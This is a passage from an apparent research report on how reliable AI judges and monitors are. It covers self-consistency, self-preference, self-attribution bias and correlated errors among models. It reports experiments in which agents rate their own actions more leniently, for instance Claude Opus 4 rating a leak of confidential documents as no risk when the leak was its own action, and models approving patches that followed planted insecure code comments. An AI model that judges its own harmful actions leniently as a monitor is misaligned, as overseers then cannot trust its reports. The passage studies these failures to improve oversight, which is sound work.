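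Other detectors also did worse on repeated errors. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.53 to 0.75. A small classifier that uses the model's activations scored 0.75 to 0.86, and adding a second model's activations raised this to between 0.81 and 0.93. But Tan and colleagues had to train these classifiers on answers already marked right or wrong.

Stronger models can also be consistently wrong. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, most of them from professional exams. The models answered several versions of each question, such as rewordings, translations and versions with the options reordered. They were wrong 8.7% of the time, and 60% of the wrong answers had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, a common threshold for trusting an answer. In 78% of those cases, every version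 of the question produced the same wrong answer. Accepting only consistent answers lowered the error rate to 5.8%, and a stricter threshold barely lowered it further.

The most consistent model may not be the most accurate. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate course collected, mostly from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. Nobody recorded which model versions the course used, but in Ding's smaller rerun with known versions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini and no more accurate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Sonnet 4.6 and slightly less accurate, though that comparison used only 48 questions.

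Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across all the orders on only 56% of questions. Shuffling the options between samples is an easy way to expose agreement caused by their order, but it can't detect a false belief that produces the same answer in every order.

Two attempts at a question are not enough to tell false beliefs from guesses. *MortarBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that process mortgage applications, poses each question with two different sets of documents. After a wrong answer on the first version, GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to get the second wrong as after a correct one, and a Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely. The paper concludes that false beliefs cause the overwhelming majority of errors. But a model that tossed a coin on a tenth of the questions and got the rest right would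 have a ratio of 19, even though all its errors were random. Sampling each question many times would distinguish guesses from false beliefs, because guesses would split evenly while a false belief would keep producing the same answer.

### Weighting samples by confidence

If a model is less sure of its wrong answers, giving confident samples more weight should improve the vote. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, had models rate each of their own answers and gave sample i, with confidence cᵢ, the weight

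wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/T) / (the sum of exp(cⱼ/T) over all samples j)

A very large T weights all samples equally, as in an ordinary vote, and a very small T selects the single most confident sample. T was chosen using labelled questions.

Across nine models and four benchmarks, the best version of confidence-weighted voting matched the accuracy of an ordinary vote with 46% fewer samples (10 instead of 18.6). When both methods used ten samples, it was about 1% more accurate. This version asked the model to mark its answer 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and used the probability the model gave to "1" as the confidence, rather than a confidence stated in words. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the right one had the higher confidence 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

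Using the model's stated confidence of 0 or 1 directly gave the best calibration of the methods tested, but saved only 10% of samples. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain why with an imaginary model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% on hard ones. If it reports 95% confidence in every answer to an easy question and 5% in every answer to a hard one, it is perfectly calibrated. But all the samples for any one question then have the same weight, so weighting them does not change the vote.

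Weighting votes by confidence can't help when every sample gives the same wrong answer, because that answer wins under any weights. When samples disagree, the wrong ones may be as confident as the right ones. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Qwen2.5-7B's minority answers typically had odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next option, probably because the written reasoning had determined the answer before the model stated it.

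Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on the eight set-ups and five benchmarks, and the weighted vote was not significantly better than a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations. The two votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56% of cases. Taubenfeld and colleagues found a small average gain in accuracy, using thousands of questions on most benchmarks. Althoubi's largest benchmark had 500 questions, too few to detect a gain of that size reliably, so the two results do not contradict each other.

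### Where voting still helps

Voting still helps when wrong answers can be spread across many values. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, voting over eight samples raised the accuracy of Althoubi's reasoning models by 9.2 points. On problems that a model mostly got right, voting almost never replaced the right answer with a wrong one. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that majority voting also beat more elaborate methods that used the same amount of computation, such as having a model revise its answer repeatedly, on MATH, AIME and GPQA.

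Ding calculated that stopping as soon as the samples reached a consensus would have reduced the average number of samples from 50 to 20 without changing the error rate. But more samples are not always the best use of compute. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B was right 94.8% of the time when it reasoned once, using about four times as much text as a single answer without reasoning. The majority of eight answers without reasoning was right only 89.4% of the time, and those answers used about twice as much text as reasoning once.

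The finance experiment shows how much disagreement can help in deciding which answers to check. Inconsistent answers made up 10% of the total but contained 40% of the errors. About one in three inconsistent answers had an error, compared with one in seventeen consistent answers.

### Without an answer key

The researchers needed an answer key to measure how many consistent answers were wrong in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample in each new field before relying on consistency there, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 6 of 100 unanimous verdicts are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. Even 100 labels would be hard to obtain for changes of forty thousand lines.

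*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions, so labels from easier work are a poor substitute. The paper also describes how errors can grow when developers have no other labels and train a model on its own majority answers. If the most common answer is wrong, training rewards the samples that gave it and not the ones that were right. The wrong answer becomes more common in the next round, so the model grows more consistent and the disagreement that might have warned an overseer disappears.

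## Experiments on models grading their own work

The most capable grader available for a piece of work is often the model that produced it. Many models score their own output higher than its quality warrants, a bias researchers call self-preference. The size of this bias is hard to measure because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. If one model's code works on 90% of problems and another's works on 50%, a fair judge will usually choose the first model's code, even if the first model is the judge.

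### Separating bias from better answers

The first well-known experiments concerned self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from other people's or models' text. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 and other models could recognise their own news summaries and also favoured them. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, recount that stronger recognition went with stronger bias, and that fine-tuning intensified both. This suggested that models favour their own text because they recognise it. But early tests did not compare the judges' choices with an independent verdict on which answer was better, as Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*

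*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' verdicts on their own answers with verdicts from outside models. Each judge chose between its own answers and another model's, and three uninvolved models voted on the same pairs. The DBG score is the percentage of wins the judge gave its own answers minus the percentage they received in the outside vote, so a positive score indicates self-preference. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself 52.3% of the wins, while Llama gave it 50.0%. The outside vote gave Qwen 54.5%, so it had slightly underrated itself. The outside verdicts agreed with human ones on only 74 of 100 pairs, so a DBG score of two or three points means little.

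The DBG score can overstate a model's bias toward its own work, especially when the model is a weak judge. Suppose a small model's answers deserve to win 5% of comparisons. If it can't tell good answers from bad and picks at random, it gives itself 50% of the wins and scores 45 points, even though it doesn't prefer its own work. Chen and colleagues found a score of 41.7 points for a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. They conclude that larger models are less biased, but the larger model may just be better at judging in general.

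Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this. They took questions on which the judge had given a wrong or inferior answer and a second model a better one, and measured the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with a similarly poor answer from a third model and had the judge vote again. Self-preference is the difference:

self-preference = P(vote for own poor answer) − P(vote for another model's poor answer)

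A judge that guesses at random scores zero on this measure. Some of their results on short programming problems are below.

| Judge | Votes for its own faulty code | Votes for other models' faulty code | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.1% | 50.5% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 14.8% | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6% | 28.6% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.7% | 29.7% | 9.0 |
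| Gemma-2-27B | 41.0% | 32.6% | 8.4 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, self-preference was 89.6% smaller than earlier methods would have reported, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The 2024 result on news summaries reversed. In one set of articles, GPT-4 had a 49% chance of choosing its own inferior summary, 18 percentage points lower than its chance of choosing another model's inferior summary.

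Wrong verdicts are a problem for an overseer even when self-preference doesn't cause them. On a general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time. Under the control, only 19 points of that count as self-preference, but the other 43 points are still wrong verdicts. The cause affects the choice of remedy, because hiding the author's name will not improve a judge that can't recognise the right answer to a question it got wrong.

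In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of answers that two reference models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other out of ten. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models'. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in both presentation orders for 74% of pairs, compared with a 43% rate for a given answer in pairs that didn't include its own. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 19% and 42%. These scores mix self-preference with taste, since a judge that likes and writes long answers would appear to favour itself.

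### Coding tests and medical advice

Programming allows a stricter check, because running the code shows whether a judgment is correct. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models write solutions to 177 recent contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Each model then read all the programs and predicted, one hidden test at a time, whether each program would pass. To measure bias, the researchers took the share of failed tests that a judge marked as passed for its own programs and divided it by the same share for programs by unrelated models.

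| Judge | Own failures missed | Unrelated models' failures missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly, more than any other judge. Someone choosing a judge by overall accuracy would have picked it without learning that it missed 128 of its own 337 failures. Its own failures were too few to affect the average much.

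The mistakes that remain when a model programs well are probably subtle, which would make them harder for any judge to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 still missed its own failures 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12 times as often as Qwen3-235B's. Each comparison used fewer than 250 tests, so the true ratios could be much lower or higher, but they are very unlikely to be near 1.

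This seems to conflict with Roytburg and colleagues' study, in which much of the self-preference disappeared. But their judges were older, weaker models that often voted for faulty code whoever had written it. GPT-5 rarely misses faults in other models' programs, so its tendency to miss faults is almost entirely specific to its own. It may favour its own work, or it may misread a problem the same way when writing a program and when judging it, so that the mistake looks correct both times. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and in either case the overseer is left with a missed fault.

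Pombal and colleagues did find a link between self-recognition and bias. They asked nine of the judges whether each program was their own. The bias ratio was 1.9 on programs the judges correctly recognised as their own and 0.7 on those they failed to recognise. Recognition may not be the cause, however, because the recognisable programs may also be the ones that most closely follow the model's usual way of solving a problem.

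The study also covered HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by people. Many of the criteria are matters of judgment, such as whether an answer communicates well, so the reference was a majority vote of five models from different developers. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the reference did, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher. A 4.6-point gap could change the ranking of leading models. But because the reference is a panel of models, these figures are less certain than the ones for code.

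### The same action in two conversations

In all these experiments, the judge's own work differed from the work it was compared with. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept the work the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, a user's message in a fresh conversation presents an action and asks the model to rate it. In the "previous turn" format, the action appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model acts and rates the action in a single response. Self-attribution bias occurs when the model rates an action more favourably because the conversation implies that the model took it.

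Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on four coding and tool-use datasets. In one, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated whether the patches were correct, and the researchers checked the ratings against the projects' own tests. For another, the researchers planted code comments that encouraged insecure practices, kept the patches that followed them, and asked models to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the patch. A third dataset had 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, many involving phishing emails. The last was a simulated company mailbox in which the model could leak confidential documents.

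On the first dataset, judges in a fresh conversation rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the patch was in the model's own previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Ratings of broken patches rose more than ratings of working ones, so raising the pass mark can't fully correct the error.

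Some individual shifts were much larger. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction. In the mailbox simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

Merely telling a model that it wrote the patch had little effect. Khullar and colleagues presented insecure patches in a fresh conversation and told the model that it had written them, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote them. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten. On the coding tasks, the bias was strongest when the code was in the model's own turn and the model had written it. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, the result was still 99% when another model's code was inserted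 as though it were Claude's earlier message.

A developer could approve a bad monitor even after testing it carefully. Developers usually test a monitor by collecting fixed examples with known labels, most of them written by people or other models, and inserting them into the conversation format the monitor will use. On that test, asking an agent to rate its last action works as well as asking for the rating in a fresh conversation. In use, however, the agent rates actions it has just taken, and its accuracy drops. If the developer has also used the fixed examples to set the rating that raises an alarm, too many of the agent's bad actions will fall below it.

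The experiments used short conversations and simple prompts, so the effect on an agent that has worked for hours could be larger or smaller. The bias also shifted ratings in the prepared computer-use scenarios, where the judge had taken none of the actions.

### What each remedy leaves

Judging the work in a fresh conversation is the obvious remedy for self-attribution bias, and it restored the 99% figure on Khullar and colleagues' coding task. It doesn't remove the other problem, since GPT-5 missed 38% of its own failures in the LiveCodeBench study even though the judges there worked in separate conversations.

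A fresh session may also do little to improve ordinary review. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, and scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and a second review in the original session scored clearly worse, at 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference from a fresh session could be due to chance. Because Song planted the errors, the experiment can't show whether a fresh session helps a model find its own mistakes. A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), adds that the records of these reviews contain no raw model output, which makes the scores hard to check.

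Hiding the author's name should achieve little, because stating it made little difference. The text can still reveal the author, so Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite both answers in the same style. Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and the 70-billion-parameter version's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on disguising authorship, this time with their stricter control, two of the three judges had no self-preference left to remove. Rewriting is riskier for code than for prose. A formatting program can safely standardise the layout, but a model that rewrites the logic may remove or add a flaw, and the judge would then be reviewing a different program.

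Barzdukas and colleagues tried to remove self-preference by changing a model's internal activations. They had Llama-3.1-8B choose between its own news summaries and GPT-3.5's. They used examples of biased and unbiased choices to derive steering vectors, which are fixed sets of numbers added to the activations while the model judges. Three of their four vectors reversed 97% of the choices in which the model had wrongly preferred its own summary. Fine-tuning reversed 49%, and a written warning about self-preference reversed none.

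The same three vectors also reversed between 47% and 93% of the choices in which the model had rightly preferred its own summary. If a judge chose its own work 100 times and was right 70 times, the most selective vector would correct 29 wrong choices but reverse 33 right ones, leaving the judge less accurate. Fine-tuning reversed only 11% of the right choices. It would correct 15 of this judge's wrong choices and reverse 8 right ones, making the judge more accurate overall.

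In Yang and colleagues' tests, the bias fell by 31.5% on average when the judge chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Longer reasoning does not reliably reduce bias. Khullar and colleagues found that it had no consistent effect on self-attribution bias, and Pombal and colleagues found that it didn't reduce self-preference on a test of following instructions. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking for reasoning before the verdict helped some judges but seemed to make Qwen models more biased.

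### Checking by another family

The remaining remedy is to give the work to a model from another family, meaning a separate line of models, usually from a different developer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared this with self-checking, using 37 open models and nine sets of problems with known answers. They measured a checker's gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

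Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the checker instead accepts 90% of the wrong answers, there is no gain, even though it still accepts 90% of the right ones.

Checking by a model from another family gave the largest gains, and self-checking gave the smallest. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of their own wrong answers but slightly fewer wrong answers from other families. Self-checking may have helped least partly because recent reasoning models already check their work as they write, which leaves less for another round to find. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared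 with 1–2% for two older families.

These averages favour outside checking more than they should. A checker's gain can't exceed the author's error rate, so a model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points by checking itself. It can add far more when it checks a weak author, and most of the outside authors a strong model checks are weaker than it is. Pairs of models from different families provide better evidence. The more similar two models' answers were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes, which is relevant to judging how independent rival models are.

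On LiveCodeBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 30% of its own failures, while GPT-5 missed about 6% of those same failures. GPT-5 was also the more accurate judge overall, so the difference isn't entirely due to its judging another model's code. Claude missed 17% of unrelated models' failures on average, and GPT-5's failures are harder to spot than most, so having Claude check GPT-5's code probably helps less than the reverse. A majority vote of judges from five model families, including GPT-5's, reduced the bias ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to 4.2. But that ratio would also fall if the panel missed more of the other models' failures, so it doesn't show how many more of GPT-5's failures the panel caught.

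*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 benefited from reviewing its own drafts, but Claude Opus 4.7 did not. Claude spent 86 seconds on each first draft, compared with 39 for Codex, so it may already have caught the errors that a review would find. In one case, a model reviewing its own draft replaced correct logic with a version that failed the hidden tests.

### The engineer's forty thousand lines

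The engineer who must decide by evening could ask the coding agent, at the end of its session, whether the change is safe. This takes the least effort, but the agent's answer is prone to self-attribution bias. Anthropic has a second agent review the change without seeing the original conversation. That should avoid most of the bias, but the second agent may misunderstand the permission rules in the same way as the first.

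Suppose the change contains 50 faults that a suitable test would reveal, and that the model misses faults at the rates GPT-5 did on LiveCodeBench. A developer who had tested the model on other models' code would expect it to miss one of the 50, but it would miss 19 in its own code. Contest programs are much shorter than this change, so the real numbers could be quite different, but a test on other authors' bugs would probably still overstate how well the model reviews its own code.

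A better test would use the model's own past failures, such as changes that engineers had to reverse, and present them in the same format as the real review. If a model from another family judged the same failures, the developer could see which reviewer missed fewer. The test would still include only failures that somebody had noticed.

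## Experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes

GPT-5 caught most of the failures that Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed in its own code, so a model from a second company can help catch errors. How much it helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured this mainly with exam questions, because the correct answers are known and hundreds of models have already attempted them.

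### Two measures of shared error

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. It excludes all other questions because accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would choose the same one a third of the time.

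That rate ignores how often the two models fail together in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that reflects both, called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (A − E)/(1 − E)

Here A is the observed agreement. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option and add up the products over all the options. A is the average of these totals. E is the agreement to expect from two independent models with the same accuracies as these. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of q₁ and q₂, and every question has k options, then

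E = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)/(k − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a value near 1 means they are almost interchangeable.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, both get the same 10 questions wrong, and each puts all its probability on one option. Their expected agreement, E, is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If they choose the same wrong option on all 10 shared failures, their observed agreement, A, is 0.80 and CAPA is 0.42. If they choose different wrong options every time, A is 0.70 and CAPA is 0.13. The ordinary correlation between their errors is 0.375 in both cases, because it depends only on whether each answer was wrong. When the only possible verdicts are safe and unsafe, two models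 that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer, so this distinction does not arise.

CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. In an example from Goel and colleagues' paper, two models answer two questions, each with two options. Both models favour the first option each time, but it is correct for only one question. One model gives the first option probabilities of 90% and 80%, and the other gives it 70% and 60%. Comparing only whether their answers are right or wrong would rate the models as identical, but their CAPA is 0.21.

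### Which models fail alike

Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% expected by chance.

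Some pairs of models from different companies made surprisingly similar mistakes. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

They also estimated how much each shared feature added to agreement, holding the others fixed. On Hugging Face, models from the same developer agreed on errors 6.6 points more, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while agreement was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. An overseer who pairs two leading models from rival companies therefore avoids the developer effect but not the larger accuracy effect.

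Goel and colleagues also found that similarity rises with capability. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in its group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups in all 14 subjects of one test and on most tasks of another. Harder questions produced only slightly higher similarity, so difficulty explains little of the trend. A simpler measure based on right and wrong answers also rose, but a comparison of the models' whole probability distributions showed no clear trend.

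The rise was steeper among models tuned to follow instructions, perhaps because developers tune them on similar data. Goel and colleagues also tried an unusual architecture, Mamba, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models differ. But their figures suggest it could help. After instruction tuning, a Falcon model built on Mamba had a CAPA of 0.07 with Llama 3.1 8B, while a Falcon model built on an ordinary transformer had 0.17. The Mamba model's similarity was also less than half the transformer's when each was compared with a Mistral model, and in both comparisons before tuning. However, this is a single pair of Falcon models, and their training may have differed in other ways.

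### Judges and the models that resemble them

Goel and colleagues then tested whether a judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions in their own words, and nine judges marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). After adjustment for the models' accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received was between 0.35 and 0.65 for all nine judges.

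Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge could produce the same pattern without any preference. If it believes a wrong answer, it will accept that answer from any model that shares the belief. Kim and colleagues isolated this mechanism by using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The error in a model's grade is then

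judged accuracy − true accuracy = share where both give the same wrong answer − share where only the model is right

The first share inflated the grades of most models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own developer. The second lowered the grades of models more accurate than the judge. Goel and colleagues' judges read full answers rather than comparing answer letters, so style may also have influenced them. Their experiment can't distinguish a shared preference for a style from a shared mistake.

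### Whether the tests exaggerate the overlap

The chance levels in both studies assume that all wrong options are equally attractive, but exam writers try to include a tempting one. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70% of the models that fail, and the other two attract 15% each. Two failing models that choose independently will then pick the same wrong option 0.7² + 2 × 0.15² = 53.5% of the time, not far below the 60% on Helm. A panel will still be wrong on the tempting questions, whatever the reason its members agree. But the figures may not apply to code review, where nobody has planted tempting alternatives.

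In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. The models judged material that people had already rated, including learner essays and chatbot dialogues. From each of seven datasets with graded scales, the researchers took the 12 errors about which a decision model called Jev was most confident, and counted how often three inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong rating. To allow for popular wrong answers, they calculated how often each model gave that rating on other items with the same criterion and correct label. On that basis, independent errors would have matched Jev's 50.3% of the time, but the actual figure was 96.0%. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the expected figure was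 47.9% and the actual figure was 86.5%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors nearly as often.

This is strong evidence that a different design does not guarantee different errors, but two details weaken it. First, the Decider's training code takes some labels from an OpenAI model closely related to one of the three judges. Second, where several people had rated the same item, they disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. All the models may have followed the written criteria while the raters followed unwritten conventions. On the essays, the language models did not repeat the Decider's errors more often than chance, but they got every one of the same ratings wrong, often by a wider margin.

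Mistakes in an answer key have a similar effect, because good models agree on the true answer and are all marked wrong. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions, and two models are marked wrong on all 30. If their errors on the other questions are independent and each model gets 95% of those right, their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.36. If each gets only 70% right, the apparent correlation is 0.07. Faulty keys could therefore make models' errors look more alike as the models improve, even if nothing else changes. Goel and colleagues used tests that leading models were far from mastering, which limits the problem in their data, but the problem is serious for tests of current models.

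*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed, then examined the ten that were hardest for the models. Two of the ten required a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous, one depended on a contested doctrine, and one included the answer option "thirty percent (10%)".

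Models still make the same mistakes when the labels are more reliable. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven developers on questions that 100 people had each answered. On the 179 questions where at least 80 of the 100 agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. In the finance experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 items. Both models were wrong on 282 items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. On 159 of the 282, each model was also consistently wrong across rewordings. The excess is too large to be an accident, but it is less certain than the count suggests because many of the items are variants of one another.

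### From correlation to a vote

Neither CAPA nor the rate of matching wrong answers can go into the formula for the effective number of judges, which needs the ordinary correlation between errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that correlation. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the average across all pairs of judges was 0.391. The nine judges were therefore worth

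9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent ones, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the figure above 2.6. To check whether hard questions explained the overlap, the researcher shuffled each judge's errors among questions on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty of that sort accounts for little.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The errors of two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different developers. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel's worth to 1.93. Asking for written reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.46.

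The same figures can be used to estimate how much a single outside reviewer would catch. If an author and a reviewer each miss 10% of flaws and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, 4.5% of all flaws are missed by both. The reviewer therefore misses 45% of the flaws the author missed, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. A second model with that correlation would still be worth having, since it would catch slightly more than half of the flaws the author missed. Nobody has measured the correlation for long code changes, and it could be higher or lower.

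Majority votes among these models gave little or no improvement on the best member.

| Task | Judges | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence inference, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

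Comparing a vote with the best single model slightly understates the value of voting, because nobody can identify the best model without labels. In the law test, the vote beat 11 of its 15 members and scored well above their average of 75%, so a panel is a reasonable precaution for someone who doesn't know which model to trust. But the other four members, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, each did better alone than the vote did. Unequal accuracy among the models explains some of that gap, and shared errors explain the rest.

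Manrique and colleagues attribute nearly all of voting's failures to shared errors. They report that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. They conclude that the group produced correct answers that voting could not recover. The 98.4% is very weak evidence for this, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The 87% is also hard to compare with Kim and colleagues' 60%, which is calculated over pairs of models. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, every question that only one model failed counts as 100% agreement.

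They also found that the strongest models gave the most similar answers, and that Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more with Gemini than with Claude Sonnet. But they measured similarity by raw agreement, which is high between any two accurate models, so this adds little to the evidence that more accurate models make more similar errors.

### Forecasts

Forecasting questions don't include tempting wrong answers written by an examiner, and events eventually show which answer was correct. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to 1.2 independent ones.

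That number is a correct measure of how little averaging can reduce the error, but it is too high as a measure of how much the models' beliefs have in common. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. The errors of two ideal forecasters who gave every event its true probability would have a correlation of 1, although neither had made a mistake. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. The same problem affects Kim and colleagues' test of 20 models as résumé screeners. The models' errors had a typical correlation of about 0.65, but they were measured against human ratings, so any oddity in those ratings counted as an error for every model.

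Douven tested whether combining forecasts from a larger group of models could still improve accuracy, using 15 models and 94 prediction-market questions settled after the models' training data ended. He scored forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The plain average of the 15 models' forecasts scored 0.313. Two combinations with weights learned from earlier questions scored 0.241 and 0.264, better than any single model.

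A forecaster who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25, which is better than the plain average, every individual model and one of the two learned combinations. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from pulling overconfident forecasts towards 50%. But the learned combinations were also better at telling true statements from false ones. They ranked a true statement above a false one 63% and 66% of the time, while the plain average did so 50% of the time, which is chance. In the simpler combination, a model's weight depended more on how independent its errors were than on how accurate it was. Douven needed 160 questions with known answers to learn those weights.

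## Experiments on weaker judges and weighted panels

Other models can fail as judges because they share the judged system's errors or because they are less capable than it is. Researchers have tested how well a single weaker judge can evaluate a stronger system, and whether many weak judges can form a good panel when their judgments are weighted unequally.

### One weaker judge

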